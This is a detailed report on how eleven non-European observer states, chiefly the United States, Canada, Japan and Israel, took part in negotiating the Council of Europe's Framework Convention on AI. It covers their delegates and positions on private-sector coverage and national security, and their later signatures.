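# Non-European delegations in the negotiation of the Council of Europe's AI convention

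## How eleven non-European states came to negotiate a Council of Europe treaty

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the Framework Convention) is the first binding international treaty on AI. It opened for signature in September 2024. States that join it commit to keeping activities involving AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, all three of which appear in its full title. The Council's Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), chaired by the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider, negotiated the text between April 2022 and March 2024.

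Eleven states that do not belong to the Council of Europe took part in the negotiations: the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel, Mexico, Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Peru, Uruguay and the Holy See. All but the Holy See are outside Europe. None had a vote, but they had a stake in the outcome, especially in the dispute over whether the treaty should bind private companies.

### The Council of Europe and its treaties

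The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 member states, based in Strasbourg. Ten western European states founded it in 1949. It is separate from the European Union, though all 27 EU states belong to it. Its decision-making body, the Committee of Ministers, consists of the members' foreign ministers or their deputies. Its best-known treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights, is closed to non-member states.

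Many of the Council of Europe's other treaties are open to non-European states. Each treaty binds only the states that ratify it, so outsiders can join one without joining the organisation. Letting them in is practical when a treaty's subject crosses borders. The United States, Canada and Japan helped to draft the Convention on Cybercrime, which opened for signature in Budapest in 2001, and all three later ratified it. Argentina, Mexico and Uruguay are parties to the organisation's 1981 data protection convention. Several of the eleven therefore knew the Council of Europe's methods before the AI talks began.

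Mario Hernández Ramos, the Spanish law professor who later chaired the CAI, attributes the openness of the Framework Convention to the organisation's "universal vocation". On the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* page, he writes that non-members may sign whether or not they took part in the drafting. Under the treaty's final clauses, however, among non-members, only those that took part in the CAI's negotiations may sign at once, on the same footing as member states. Any other non-member must wait until the treaty is in force, and then needs an invitation from the Committee of Ministers and the consent of every existing party.

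### From the CAHAI to the CAI

The Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) did the preparatory work for the treaty from 2019 to 2021. It completed a feasibility study in December 2020 and a paper on the possible elements of a legal framework a year later. The CAI succeeded it in early 2022 to negotiate the treaty. The CAI's mandate ran until the end of 2025, when, according to the Council of Europe, a steering committee for new and emerging digital technologies replaced it.

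The CAI had only recently taken over from the CAHAI when it held its first plenary (full meeting) in Rome. The Council of Europe's *List of Participants* (2022) for that meeting puts six non-member states under the heading "Observers states to the CAHAI". This suggests that they had moved over from the earlier committee, though the heading may just be left over from an old template.

### How the eleven gained entry

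Canada, the Holy See, Japan, Mexico and the United States hold observer status with the Council of Europe itself, which entitled them to send representatives to the CAI without a separate application. The Holy See has had this status since 1970 and Mexico, the most recent of the five, since 1999. Some of them also keep diplomats in Strasbourg for this role. On the Council of Europe list for Rome, both Mexican delegates came from the country's observer mission, and one of the two Americans was the consul general, who was also deputy permanent observer.

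Israel does not have that status. Its parliament is an observer at the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, but that does not give the Israeli government a seat in intergovernmental committees. The CAI's terms of reference named Israel separately, and Israel attended from the Rome plenary onwards.

Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Peru and Uruguay came in while the negotiation was under way. The Council of Europe notes that further observer states joined after it had published the terms of reference, but gives no dates. The participant lists narrow them down:

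- **January to April 2023.** Only the original six observer states have entries in the Council of Europe's *List of Participants* (2023) for the third plenary, in the Council of Europe's *List of Participants* (2023) for the fourth, and in the Council of Europe list that follows them, which by its number belongs to the fifth plenary in April.
- **June or October 2023.** Argentina, Costa Rica, Peru and Uruguay all have entries in the Council of Europe's *List of Participants* (2023) for the seventh plenary, held on 24–26 October. One plenary, from 31 May to 2 June, fell in between, so each of the four first appeared at one of those two meetings.
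- **December 2023 or January 2024.** Australia has no entry in October. It has eight delegates on a list by the Council of Europe (2024) that appears to belong to the ninth plenary, in late January. Its first appearance was therefore at that meeting or at the eighth plenary in early December.

The earlier lists have no headings for these five states, so the states were probably not yet observers. When an observer state sent nobody, the secretariat kept the state's heading and wrote "No representative" beneath it, as it did for the Holy See in October 2023.

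The timing limited what they could influence. Argentina, Costa Rica, Peru and Uruguay missed at least the first five of the ten plenaries, and Australia missed at least the first seven. The Council of Europe now also counts Cameroon, Ecuador and Ghana among the CAI's observer states, but none of them appears on the list for the final negotiating plenary.

### What an observer state could and could not do

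An observer state could argue for changes to the text in the plenaries. It could also take part in the drafting group, the closed meeting where states and the European Union negotiated the text from January 2023. Civil society organisations, which the CAI also admitted as observers, could not.

Observer states could not vote in the CAI, and in practice they did not hold its offices. On the Council of Europe list for Rome, the chair, the vice-chair and the seven other members of the bureau, which steers the committee's work between plenaries, all come from member states. The Committee of Ministers, where only member states vote, made the final decision.

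The members wanted countries outside Europe to sign the treaty, so lacking a vote probably mattered less to a state whose signature they valued. Such a state could press its case by saying what it would not accept, while others could rely only on their arguments.

### Timeline

The dates of the plenaries, of the adoption and of the opening for signature are those given by the Council of Europe.

| Date | Event |
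|---|---|
| 4–6 April 2022 | First plenary, in Rome, with six observer states |
| 21–23 September 2022 | Second plenary |
| 11–13 January 2023 | Third plenary; the drafting group begins in the same month |
| 1–3 February 2023 | Fourth plenary |
| 19–21 April 2023 | Fifth plenary, still with six observer states |
| 31 May–2 June 2023 | Sixth plenary |
| 24–26 October 2023 | Seventh plenary, with Argentina, Costa Rica, Peru and Uruguay now listed |
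| 5–8 December 2023 | Eighth plenary |
| 23–26 January 2024 | Ninth plenary, with Australia now listed |
| 11–14 March 2024 | Tenth plenary, the last of the negotiation |
| 17 May 2024 | The Committee of Ministers adopts the Framework Convention |
| 5 September 2024 | The treaty opens for signature in Vilnius |

### The participant lists as evidence of who led

The CAI's secretariat published a list of participants for each plenary, giving every delegate's name and usually their post. These lists are the main public record of who represented the eleven states, but they are much weaker evidence of who led each delegation.

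On the Council of Europe list for Rome, 25 delegates have the title "Head of Delegation", all of them from member states and none from among the twelve observer-state delegates. No state's delegate has the title in the Council of Europe's *List of Participants* (2022) for the September plenary, and only the Georgian delegate has it in the *List of Participants* (2024) for the March plenary.

The only remaining evidence of who led a delegation is the order of names, and there is some support for treating the first-listed delegate as the probable leader. In Rome, the titled head is listed first in all 25 cases, and in 24 of them at least one colleague could have been listed first instead.

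Later lists do not always put the person who led the delegation in Rome first. Austria's head of delegation in Rome comes second on the Council of Europe list for September 2022, behind a policy officer, and Spain's comes third on the list for January 2023. Both delegations may have changed leaders, or the secretariat may have entered the names in the order they arrived.

The same uncertainty affects the observer states. Canada's first-listed delegate is the same on all eight lists (Rome; September 2022; January, February, April and October 2023; January and March 2024). Israel has three people in first place, and two of them swap positions more than once. The first American name is a State Department fellow in 2022, a White House official in early 2023 and another State Department fellow from October 2023. The White House official is listed again, in fifth place, on the Council of Europe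 list that appears to date from January 2024.

First place on a list is therefore a clue to check against official biographies and government statements. A name listed first for two years is a better clue than one listed first only once, but even then the person may be first because a diplomatic mission handled the registration.

### The size of the delegations

The table gives the number of names under each state on the Council of Europe's lists for April 2022, January 2023, October 2023 and March 2024. A dash means the state has no entry on that list, and a zero means it has an entry but sent nobody.

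| State | April 2022 | January 2023 | October 2023 | March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Canada | 5 | 11 | 11 | 14 |
| Israel | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| United States | 2 | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| Uruguay | – | – | 6 | 5 |
| Argentina | – | – | 4 | 4 |
| Australia | – | – | – | 3 |
| Costa Rica | – | – | 1 | 2 |
| Mexico | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Peru | – | – | 6 | 1 |
| Holy See | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
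| **Total** | **12** | **40** | **46** | **62** |

Japan and Canada account for nearly half of the 62 names in March 2024. Their delegations were large even compared with those of the member states. On the same Council of Europe list, only Türkiye, with 27 names, has more than Japan. The United Kingdom has 14, the same number as Canada, while France and Germany have two each.

These figures are a poor measure of influence, judging by the French and German numbers, but a better guide to how many parts of a government followed the talks. Canada's delegates in March 2024 came from the justice and foreign ministries, the Treasury Board Secretariat and the department for innovation and industry. Japan's included officials responsible for communications, trade and foreign affairs. Mexico's two delegates both worked at its mission in Strasbourg.

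The counts also need some caution because they include junior staff, such as a legal intern on the Israeli side in March 2024. The first four plenaries were hybrid meetings, so a name on those lists does not mean the person travelled. The lists contain clerical errors too. The Council of Europe list that appears to be from January 2024 has two entries for one Japanese official and the same reference number as the March list.

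### Signature, ratification and entry into force

A state that signs the Framework Convention declares its intention to join, but it is bound only if it later ratifies the treaty and the treaty is in force. According to the Council of Europe, the European Union and nine states, including Israel and the United States, signed on the opening day in Vilnius.

Five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, must ratify the treaty for it to enter into force. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed. The eleven observer states therefore could not bring the treaty into force by themselves, even if all of them ratified.

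To enter into force, the Framework Convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states. In October 2026 the Dutch government's treaty database listed only one, by the European Union, which is not a member state. Four more were therefore needed, including at least three by member states. The convention was not in force and bound none of the eleven states, although some websites wrongly state that it entered into force in 2025.

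## The United States

*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), a study from the think tank Global Public Policy Institute, says that the United States and the European Commission, which negotiated for the European Union, dominated the talks. American officials wanted binding rules on how governments use AI but would not accept them for private companies, and they got most of what they wanted on companies. They apparently wanted the treaty to cover more of national security than the Commission did, but gave way.

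Much of the evidence about American aims comes from this study, which has limits. Wade Hoxtell interviewed seven people, whom he does not name, in July and August 2025, more than a year after the negotiation ended. They were two members of the CAI's bureau, a government participant in the talks, an AI expert, and one representative each from the Commission, civil society and the private sector. Most of the detail on American legal constraints comes from the government participant, who may therefore be American, but Hoxtell does not give a nationality.

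### The delegates

Three people were listed first in the American entry over the two years, and none had the title of head of delegation. Jesse Dunietz is first on the Council of Europe's list for April 2022 and on the September list in Council of Europe (2022). Dunietz was at the State Department's human rights bureau on a fellowship from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which places scientists in government offices.

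Mark Latonero of the White House science office is first and Dunietz second on the Council of Europe (2023) list for January 2023. Matthew O'Shaughnessy, an AI policy fellow in the same State Department bureau, is first on the Council of Europe (2023) list for October. He remained first for the last two plenaries of the negotiation, in January and March 2024.

| Plenary | First-listed delegate | Other parts of government present |
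|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Jesse Dunietz, State Department | None |
| September 2022 | Jesse Dunietz, State Department | Justice, Defense |
| January 2023 | Mark Latonero, White House | State, Justice, National Security Council, National Security Agency, Agency for International Development |
| October 2023 | Matthew O'Shaughnessy, State Department | Justice, National Institute of Standards and Technology |
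| January 2024 | Matthew O'Shaughnessy, State Department | Justice, White House |
| March 2024 | Matthew O'Shaughnessy, State Department | Justice, White House |

Latonero was deputy director of the National AI Initiative Office, the most senior title of the three, so he is the most likely to have formally led the delegation, at least in early 2023. Dunietz and O'Shaughnessy both held fellowships, which are usually temporary posts. They may have managed the work from day to day while someone else had the authority to commit the government.

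Elizabeth Amory, a State Department lawyer for human rights and refugees, and Kathryn McKenzie, a lawyer in the Justice Department's privacy and civil liberties office, are the only Americans on all five Council of Europe lists from September 2022 onwards. In March 2024, four of the seven Americans listed came from the Justice Department, including two from its computer crime section and a prosecutor who served as liaison to Eurojust, the EU agency for cooperation between prosecutors. Alex Engler, a senior policy adviser, represented the White House.

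None of the six lists includes anyone from the Federal Trade Commission, the main American consumer protection regulator. This is consistent with the US government seeing the treaty as about its own use of AI, though officials in Washington may have advised the delegation without attending.

### American aims

The Biden administration hoped that the treaty would build agreement among democracies on responsible government use of AI. A bureau member told Hoxtell that the treaty could also help in the rivalry with countries such as China. These aims gave American officials a reason to want a binding treaty that they could sign.

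Domestic law limited what US negotiators could offer. Congress was still debating whether and how to regulate AI, so the administration could act only under existing law, mainly through executive orders. The negotiators had no comprehensive national framework and did not want to act before Congress did. They therefore argued for high-level principles and a treaty limited to the public sector.

The European Commission was negotiating the EU's AI Act, a detailed law covering both public bodies and companies, and needed the treaty to be compatible with it. Commission officials deliberately slowed the CAI's work until the member states gave them a negotiating mandate in November 2022. According to the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC 2023), the EU's representatives repeatedly warned at the January 2023 plenary that the timetable was ambitious and that the treaty might come after the AI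 Act. By Hoxtell's account, serious negotiation began only that spring.

### Closing the drafting group

American officials also helped decide who could take part in the drafting. The Commission at first favoured including civil society, but gave way when the United States, the United Kingdom and some EU member states pressed for confidentiality. Hoxtell bases this on interviews with a representative of the Commission, which had lost the argument, and a representative of civil society, which had been shut out. The study is also not quite consistent about the American role, since its main text says the United States pushed for confidentiality, while a summary table says it agreed to limit the part that outsiders played.

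Governments said that a group limited to states would work faster and let delegates speak more frankly. Leaks about national positions had made bargaining harder. A state whose position was unpopular with campaigners also had an obvious interest in privacy, although the interviewees do not give this as a reason.

The objections were partly practical. The drafting group's papers were confidential, so the organisations that observed the plenary could not consult their members about them. When the CAI sent drafts out for comment, it allowed little time to reply, and civil society groups often repeated their written points aloud in the plenary to make sure delegates had noticed them. Others were objections of principle, because the CAI's terms of reference called for meaningful participation by civil society. Hoxtell concludes that the exclusion went against those terms.

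Outsiders had some information about the negotiations. The CAI published drafts in February, July and December 2023, and ICC reported in January that feedback from stakeholders would take up a substantial part of the next plenary. Government officials later credited civil society with changes to the treaty and especially to its explanatory report, the commentary published with it. But outsiders could not see how a compromise came about or which state had insisted on it, which is why the record of national positions is so thin.

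### The dispute over private companies

Everyone accepted that the treaty would bind governments. The dispute was over whether it would also apply by default to companies acting on their own behalf. Under the opt-in model, it would cover these companies only if a state chose to apply it to them, while under the opt-out model it would cover them unless the state exempted itself.

American negotiators said from the start that they could accept binding rules only for the public sector. They made an exception for companies working on behalf of public bodies, because Congress had already given the executive authority to set terms for government contractors. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 likewise applied largely to federal agencies. The negotiators argued that the executive could not commit to more without legislation from Congress. They told the other delegations that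 the United States could sign only under the opt-in model. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom backed them.

The Commission replied that AI could threaten human rights, democracy and the rule of law whoever used it, so a treaty for the public sector alone would miss much of the problem. Its officials also wanted the treaty to make clear that companies had responsibilities, even if states could choose how to enforce them. The opt-out model also had the advantage of matching the AI Act.

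The lack of authority from Congress explains why American officials could not accept an obligation to regulate companies, but it does not fully explain why they refused the opt-out model. Under that model the United States could have exempted itself and ended up with the same obligations as under the opt-in model. The difference was political, because opting out would have required an American administration to declare openly that it was exempting its companies from a human rights treaty. The final arrangement avoided that embarrassment, as Hoxtell points out.

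The Commission was in a weak position to hold out. Germany, France, Spain and at least five other EU members thought wide participation mattered more than an ambitious text, and the Commission agreed. Companies operating in the EU would have to comply with the AI Act whatever the treaty's final terms, so the EU would lose little at home by giving way. If it held out, the treaty might lose its most important non-European signatory.

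The question was still open in the winter of 2023–24. After its December plenary, the CAI published a draft dated 18 December, which included the results of the second reading and was to be the basis for the third and last. According to Digital Watch's *9th Meeting of Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)*, the draft did not prejudge the outcome, and the plan was to finish by March. The argument continued after the January plenary. On 29 January, a few days after the meeting closed, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch published an appeal against giving technology companies and security authorities a "free ride". States settled the text at the tenth plenary in March.

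Large technology companies seem to have concluded much earlier that they had little to fear from the treaty. Meta had five people on the Council of Europe list for September 2022 and Microsoft had one. Neither sent anyone in October 2023 or March 2024. Hoxtell links the fall in attendance to the publication of the July 2023 draft. American companies expected no new direct regulation from the treaty, and companies in the EU expected the AI Act to bind them anyway.

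### What Article 3(1) requires

The first part of the settlement, Article 3(1)(a) of the Framework Convention, obliges every party to apply the treaty to AI activities by public authorities and by private actors working on their behalf. If a welfare agency hires a company to run software that decides who receives benefits, the treaty covers the company's work. American negotiators could easily accept this provision because it matched the exception they had offered.

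Article 3(1)(b) deals with all other private activity. It obliges each party to "address risks and impacts" from that activity in a way that conforms with the treaty's object and purpose. A party can do this in either of two ways:

- **Apply the treaty to companies.** The party applies Chapters II to VI to private actors. These chapters contain the treaty's main obligations, including its principles, remedies and rules on risk assessment.
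- **Take other appropriate measures.** The party deals with the risks by means of its own choosing, without applying those chapters to private actors.

Each party must declare which option it has chosen, either when it signs or when it deposits its instrument of ratification, and can change its declaration later. Hoxtell credits the Commission with securing this requirement.

According to the explanatory report, a party that chooses the second route must adopt or maintain measures against the risks, not merely acknowledge them. These measures can be administrative or voluntary and need not include new legislation. The party also remains bound by its other international human rights obligations.

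If a bank uses AI to decide who gets a loan, a party that applies Chapters II to VI to companies would have to ensure that the treaty's principles and safeguards covered the bank's system. The EU could rely largely on the AI Act for this, and Hoxtell reports that EU officials expected compliance with the act to satisfy the treaty. A party that took the second route and did not apply those chapters to companies would still have to address the risk that the system discriminates, but it could point to an existing law against discrimination in lending. The United States has such a law, and if it ratified the treaty, it could probably meet much of its obligation with existing laws and voluntary schemes.

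Calling the result "opt-in" is therefore only partly right. Chapters II to VI apply to private companies only if a state chooses to apply them, but under Article 3(1) a state that makes no such choice still has to address the risks and explain how. Hoxtell writes that the opt-in approach prevailed and in one place that the treaty excludes private sector applications, but elsewhere credits the Commission with preventing a complete exclusion. That last description is closest to the treaty's text. The Council of Europe's announcement of May 2024, reproduced in CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), also presents the treaty as covering both sectors, with two ways for the private sector to comply.

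Civil society organisations strongly opposed the compromise. They argued that most of the risks the treaty was meant to address come from how companies design and use AI, and that leaving companies out would send what AlgorithmWatch called "a dangerous signal". The final text does not leave companies out, but "other appropriate measures" is so broad that two parties could make very different efforts and both claim to comply, so the criticism still has force.

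### National security

According to Hoxtell, American officials wanted the treaty to cover national security uses of AI, while the Commission wanted to leave them out. These positions were the reverse of what the dispute over companies might suggest.

The study gives two American reasons for applying the treaty to security agencies. First, governments that used AI to violate rights in the name of security could not then become parties without accepting limits on that use. The example given was China. Second, if the treaty was to shape global norms, states that respected human rights should not exempt themselves on security grounds.

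China took no part in the negotiation, so any existing party could keep it out, which weakens the argument about China. This does not affect the argument about norms, which concerns the parties' own conduct.

The Commission's position followed from EU law, which leaves national security to the member states. The member states had insisted on keeping it out of the AI Act. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the act exempted only military uses, but the final version also exempted defence and national security. The member states did not give the Commission a mandate to include national security in the treaty, so it could not compromise. The United States eventually accepted that the EU and other states could not change their position.

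Article 3 does not require parties to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests. It adds the understanding that such activities will be consistent with international law, including human rights law, and will respect democratic institutions. Civil society groups considered this wording a success, but warned that the exemption could still be used as a cover for abuses.

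The evidence for the EU's position is good, because the text of the AI Act confirms the main point, but the evidence for the American position is much thinner. Hoxtell attributes the American position to the government participant and the civil society representative, and the point about China to the civil society representative alone, and cites no press report in support. Press coverage that the study cites on other points gives a different impression of American aims. In June 2023, the news site Euractiv ran a story with a headline about the United States pushing to "water down" the treaty. Both accounts can be true, since a government can want a treaty that is narrow on companies and broad on security.

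The participant lists show that U.S. security agencies were following the talks. Jason Greene, a lawyer for data governance and AI, is listed under the Defense Department in September 2022 and under the National Security Agency in January 2023, when the National Security Council also sent an official. The lists do not show whether the agencies wanted to be covered by the convention or exempted from it, since they would have had reason to follow the talks in either case.

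### Signature and the Trump administration

The United States signed the Framework Convention on 5 September 2024, under President Biden. After taking office in January 2025, President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI. The order had been the closest domestic counterpart to the obligations in Article 3(1)(a), so its repeal removed much of the policy that had made the treaty easy for the United States to accept.

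In November 2025 Hoxtell judged it "highly unlikely" that the United States would ratify the convention under Trump, citing the government participant. The study still counted the country as a signatory, but this does not show continuing support, because a government that has lost interest in a treaty can leave it unratified. Some governments go further, as in 2002, when the Bush administration formally notified the United Nations that the United States did not intend to join the International Criminal Court, whose statute President Clinton had signed.

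American officials did not attend the CAI's fourteenth plenary in early November 2025. The Council of Europe list marks the United States as "Apologised", meaning that it had sent its apologies. Five member states have the same note, and one absence would mean little by itself, but the other four countries with observer status at the Council of Europe (Canada, the Holy See, Japan and Mexico) all took part.

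## Canada, Japan and Israel

Canada and Japan backed the opt-in model that American negotiators wanted for private companies. Israel probably did too, though the evidence is weaker. Canadian ministers had a bill before Parliament to regulate companies' use of AI, while Japan and Israel relied mainly on voluntary guidance and existing law. Israel signed the Framework Convention on the day it opened for signature in September 2024, and Canada and Japan signed five months later. None of the three had ratified it by late October 2026.

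### Evidence of support for the opt-in model

Hoxtell cites interviews and a press report from 2024 as evidence that Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported the United States. The civil society project CADE also names these three countries in *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption*, which it published during the final plenary.

The American law firm Akin also includes Israel. According to its *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024), the United States and "allies like Canada, Israel, Japan and the U.K." threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to companies, and the American-led group wanted the opt-in model. The note gives no source for this. It is dated 10 January 2024 but describes the plenary of 23–26 January in the past tense, so either the date is wrong or someone revised the text later.

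In *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty*, a commentary from just after the negotiation, Lamont (2024) also lists Israel among the states that wanted to limit the treaty to public bodies. Lamont gives no source for this either, and elsewhere names only Canada, Japan and the United States as the observers whose support the negotiators needed to keep.

| Account | Written | Canada | Japan | Israel |
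|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akin | Dated January 2024 | Backed the US | Backed the US | Backed the US |
| CADE | March 2024 | Backed the US | Backed the US | Not named |
| Lamont | March 2024 | Backed the US | Backed the US | Backed the US |
| Hoxtell | November 2025 | Backed the US | Backed the US | Not named |

The evidence that Canada and Japan supported the United States is good, since all four accounts agree and one of them draws on people who were involved. Israel appears in only two of the accounts, which cite no sources and may both rely on the same news report. The other two omit Israel but do not contradict them, because a list of the main supporters could easily leave out a smaller delegation.

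The threat not to sign is less certain for all three states, because only Akin extends it from the United States to its allies.

### Canada

#### The delegates

David Fairchild, a first secretary at Canada's mission to the United Nations in Geneva, comes first on every participant list and is the most likely leader of the delegation. Campaigners also seem to have thought him important. The *Open Letter Urges Government of Canada to Reject Private Sector Carve-Out* went to five ministers, and Fairchild is second on the long list of people copied, after Canada's ambassador to the EU and well ahead of five other officials who took part in the negotiation.

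First secretary is a middle-ranking diplomatic post, however, and some of Fairchild's colleagues held senior positions in Ottawa. Michelle Mann, general counsel at the justice department, is second on the Council of Europe (2024) list for the March plenary. Allison O'Beirne, a director at the industry department, was already on the Council of Europe list for Rome. The Government of Canada's consultation document *Share your thoughts* describes the foreign and justice departments as the core departments representing Canada. Fairchild may therefore have spoken for Canada in Strasbourg while officials in Ottawa decided what he could accept.

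The other two departments had domestic responsibilities that the treaty would affect. The Treasury Board Secretariat sets the rules for the federal government's use of automated decisions, and the industry department was responsible for the AI bill.

#### The consultations

Canadian officials asked for outside views twice, first through a survey of stakeholders in the summer of 2023. In *Notes from the IAPP Canada Managing Director, 11 Aug. 2023*, Klein (2023) encouraged privacy professionals to answer it. The Canadian Bar Association's *Council of Europe Treaty Negotiations on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reproduces the survey's nine questions.

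The first question was about the outcomes respondents wanted, including how the treaty should apply to the public and private sectors and whether it should ban AI that posed an unacceptable risk. Other questions were about how well the draft fit Canadian interests and values, and how it was likely to affect industry and innovation.

The Canadian Bar Association replied that the treaty must cover both the public and private sectors. It thought governments had a particular duty of care, because people who dislike how a government uses AI cannot switch to another provider, but it did not think this excused companies.

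It also called for Canada to press for mutual recognition of national rules, so that a Canadian developer that complied with Canadian law could sell in other countries that had joined the treaty without a separate, expensive legal review in each. This would have given companies a commercial reason to welcome regulation, but the final treaty contains no such scheme.

The second round was open to the general public from 27 November 2023 to 10 January 2024. The Government of Canada's *Share your views* (2023) invited comments from people in Canada, including businesses, unions, Indigenous groups and students, particularly on how the rights, obligations and principles in the draft might affect the public. It also noted that taking part in the negotiation did not commit Canada to adopting the treaty.

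The timing made it hard for this second round to influence the Canadian position. Officials had based their questions on the July 2023 draft, but the CAI's next draft was dated 18 December, three weeks after the consultation opened. People who replied in January were therefore commenting on a text the negotiators had already revised. The consultation closed only 13 days before the ninth plenary.

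The Government of Canada said at the start of its consultation that, for confidentiality and security reasons, it would not release the submissions or the names of those who sent them, so the submissions cannot be compared with what Canadian delegates later argued. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, records that the consultation closed but gives no outcome.

In CAIDP's *CALL FOR ACTION*, Canadian civil society leaders publicly urged the government to protect human rights from the risks of AI, whatever their source, and argued that any other position would violate the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. This legal claim is hard to defend because the Charter binds governments rather than private companies and does not oblige ministers to seek a treaty that regulates companies. Still, the campaign shows that its organisers expected the Canadian delegation to accept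 an exemption.

#### The AI bill

The Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger privacy bill. The act would have regulated companies that developed or supplied high-impact AI systems, but not federal government institutions. This scope was almost the reverse of what American negotiators wanted for the treaty.

The bill and the treaty otherwise had much in common. Hemmadi (2024), in *Canada mulls signing up to first global treaty on AI*, found that both had similar requirements for settings such as healthcare and employment. But the bill banned no uses of AI outright, while the treaty requires states to consider whether some uses are harmful enough to prohibit.

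Canada therefore probably did not support the opt-in model out of a general objection to regulating companies. Hoxtell also distinguishes Canada's broader approach to AI, which seeks to balance innovation and regulation, from the lighter regulation that the United States and the United Kingdom favour.

A more likely reason is that Parliament had not passed the bill. A treaty that covered companies by default could have tied Canada to rules its legislators were still debating. American negotiators had a similar fear about Congress. Canada's constitution also makes such a treaty harder to carry out, because provinces regulate much of private business and the federal government needs their cooperation to implement treaties in areas of provincial law.

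#### Signature

Canada did not sign when the treaty opened for signature in September 2024. The following month, Kevin Sweet, a foreign ministry spokesperson, told Hemmadi that Canada was pleased with the outcome but was still assessing the convention and consulting provinces, territories and Indigenous groups. Yukon's government supported signing, while officials in Quebec and Nova Scotia were still studying the text. British Columbia, New Brunswick and Saskatchewan declined to comment, citing election rules. In December, *The first international treaty on AI governance* (Meyer, 2024) noted that Canada had still not signed, although it had taken part in the talks and consulted the public.

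Canada's AI bill, which would have regulated companies, died on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had Parliament prorogued. Canada signed the convention five weeks later, on 11 February, during the AI Action Summit in Paris.

Global Affairs Canada's *Canada signs the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) links the signature to Canada's 2025 G7 presidency, which had AI as a core theme. Ginette Petitpas Taylor, the Treasury Board president, said the convention matched a forthcoming AI strategy for the federal public service.

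The foreign minister, Mélanie Joly, announced the signature, but the release does not name the person who signed or mention the dispute over companies. The only Canadian negotiating priority it includes is respect for international law, which almost any delegation could have claimed.

### Japan

#### Yoichi Iida and the G7

Yoichi Iida of Japan's communications ministry probably led the country's delegation, judging by his rank and his presence at the start and end of the negotiation. He was Japan's only delegate in Rome and comes first on the Council of Europe lists for September 2022 and March 2024. In 2022 he was the ministry's deputy director-general for G7 and G20 relations, and by the final plenary he was assistant vice minister for international affairs.

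Iida is not on the Council of Europe list for October 2023, where Yasunari Ueno of the same ministry is listed first. This may be because of Iida's work in the G7. Japan used its 2023 G7 presidency to launch the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of talks on the most advanced AI systems. Iida chaired the working group of officials. On 30 October, four days after the CAI's plenary ended, the G7 leaders published guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations developing such systems.

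Tetsushi Hirano probably did much of the ongoing work. He was at the Japanese consulate in Strasbourg in September 2022 and October 2023, and by March 2024 he had moved to the communications ministry's office for global digital policy.

#### Japanese aims

Iida was working on the G7's Hiroshima code, a set of voluntary rules for companies, while negotiating a binding treaty in Strasbourg. The opt-in model allowed Japan to accept legal duties for public authorities and continue to rely on guidance for businesses. An open exemption under the opt-out model would have been awkward for a country presenting itself as a leader on AI governance.

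Japanese ministries had long preferred guidelines to legislation on AI. The AI law that Japan's parliament passed in May 2025 was mainly meant to promote research and use, and it sets no penalties for companies. Under Article 3(1) of the convention, Japan could probably present its guidelines as "other appropriate measures", which may be voluntary.

The Council of Europe had looked at Japanese policy before the negotiation began. In December 2020, the CAHAI published a report with case studies of Israel, Japan and Mexico. According to Hoxtell, the report concluded that a binding instrument would usefully complement the voluntary ones.

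Japan also sent economic and security officials to the talks. The economy ministry sent two delegates in September 2022, and the data protection commission and the Cabinet Office sent one each. An official from the foreign ministry's economic security division attended in October 2023, and one from its national security division attended in March 2024. Their attendance suggests that Japan was checking what the treaty would mean for trade and security, but it does not show which wording the delegates preferred.

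#### Signature

Japan signed the convention at the same ceremony as Canada on 11 February 2025. The Council of Europe held the ceremony as part of the Paris summit, just before an event on African engagement in AI governance. Its announcement (Council of Europe, 2025) does not name the people who signed or explain the date, but the summit was at least convenient because it brought together ministers and officials from many countries. After the ceremony, every G7 country had either signed the convention or belonged to the EU, which had signed it.

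### Israel

#### The delegates

Cedric Sabbah, the director for emerging technologies at Israel's justice ministry, worked in the office of the deputy attorney general for international law. He was Israel's only representative in Rome and is listed first for September 2022 and March 2024. Lilach Ravid, a treaty lawyer at the foreign ministry, is listed first for October 2023, with Sabbah second. Sabbah is more likely to have led the delegation, but the two may have divided the work between AI policy and treaty law.

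Ziv Katzir, who ran the national programme for AI infrastructure at the Israel Innovation Authority, attended all three later meetings. The delegation to the final plenary also included Josef Gedalyahu, the innovation ministry's director for AI regulation and ethics, and two people from the national digital agency.

#### Israel's approach to regulation

In December 2023, between the CAI's eighth and ninth plenaries, Israel's innovation and justice ministries published a national policy on AI regulation and ethics. It recommended that existing regulators deal with AI in their own sectors and prefer flexible tools, such as standards and voluntary codes, to a single law covering all uses.

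Israel's policy of leaving each sector to its own regulator makes Akin's and Lamont's accounts more believable. A treaty that applied its main obligations to all private companies by default would have fitted badly with that policy, whereas Israel could sign under the opt-in model without changing it. The policy is only indirect evidence, however, since Israeli negotiators could have favoured it at home without actively supporting the American proposal.

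#### Signature and military AI

Israel signed the convention in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. GZERO Media's *Europe adopts first “binding” treaty on AI* calls Israel's willingness to take part unsurprising, because the treaty's national security exemption meant it would not cover Israel's use of AI in the war in Gaza.

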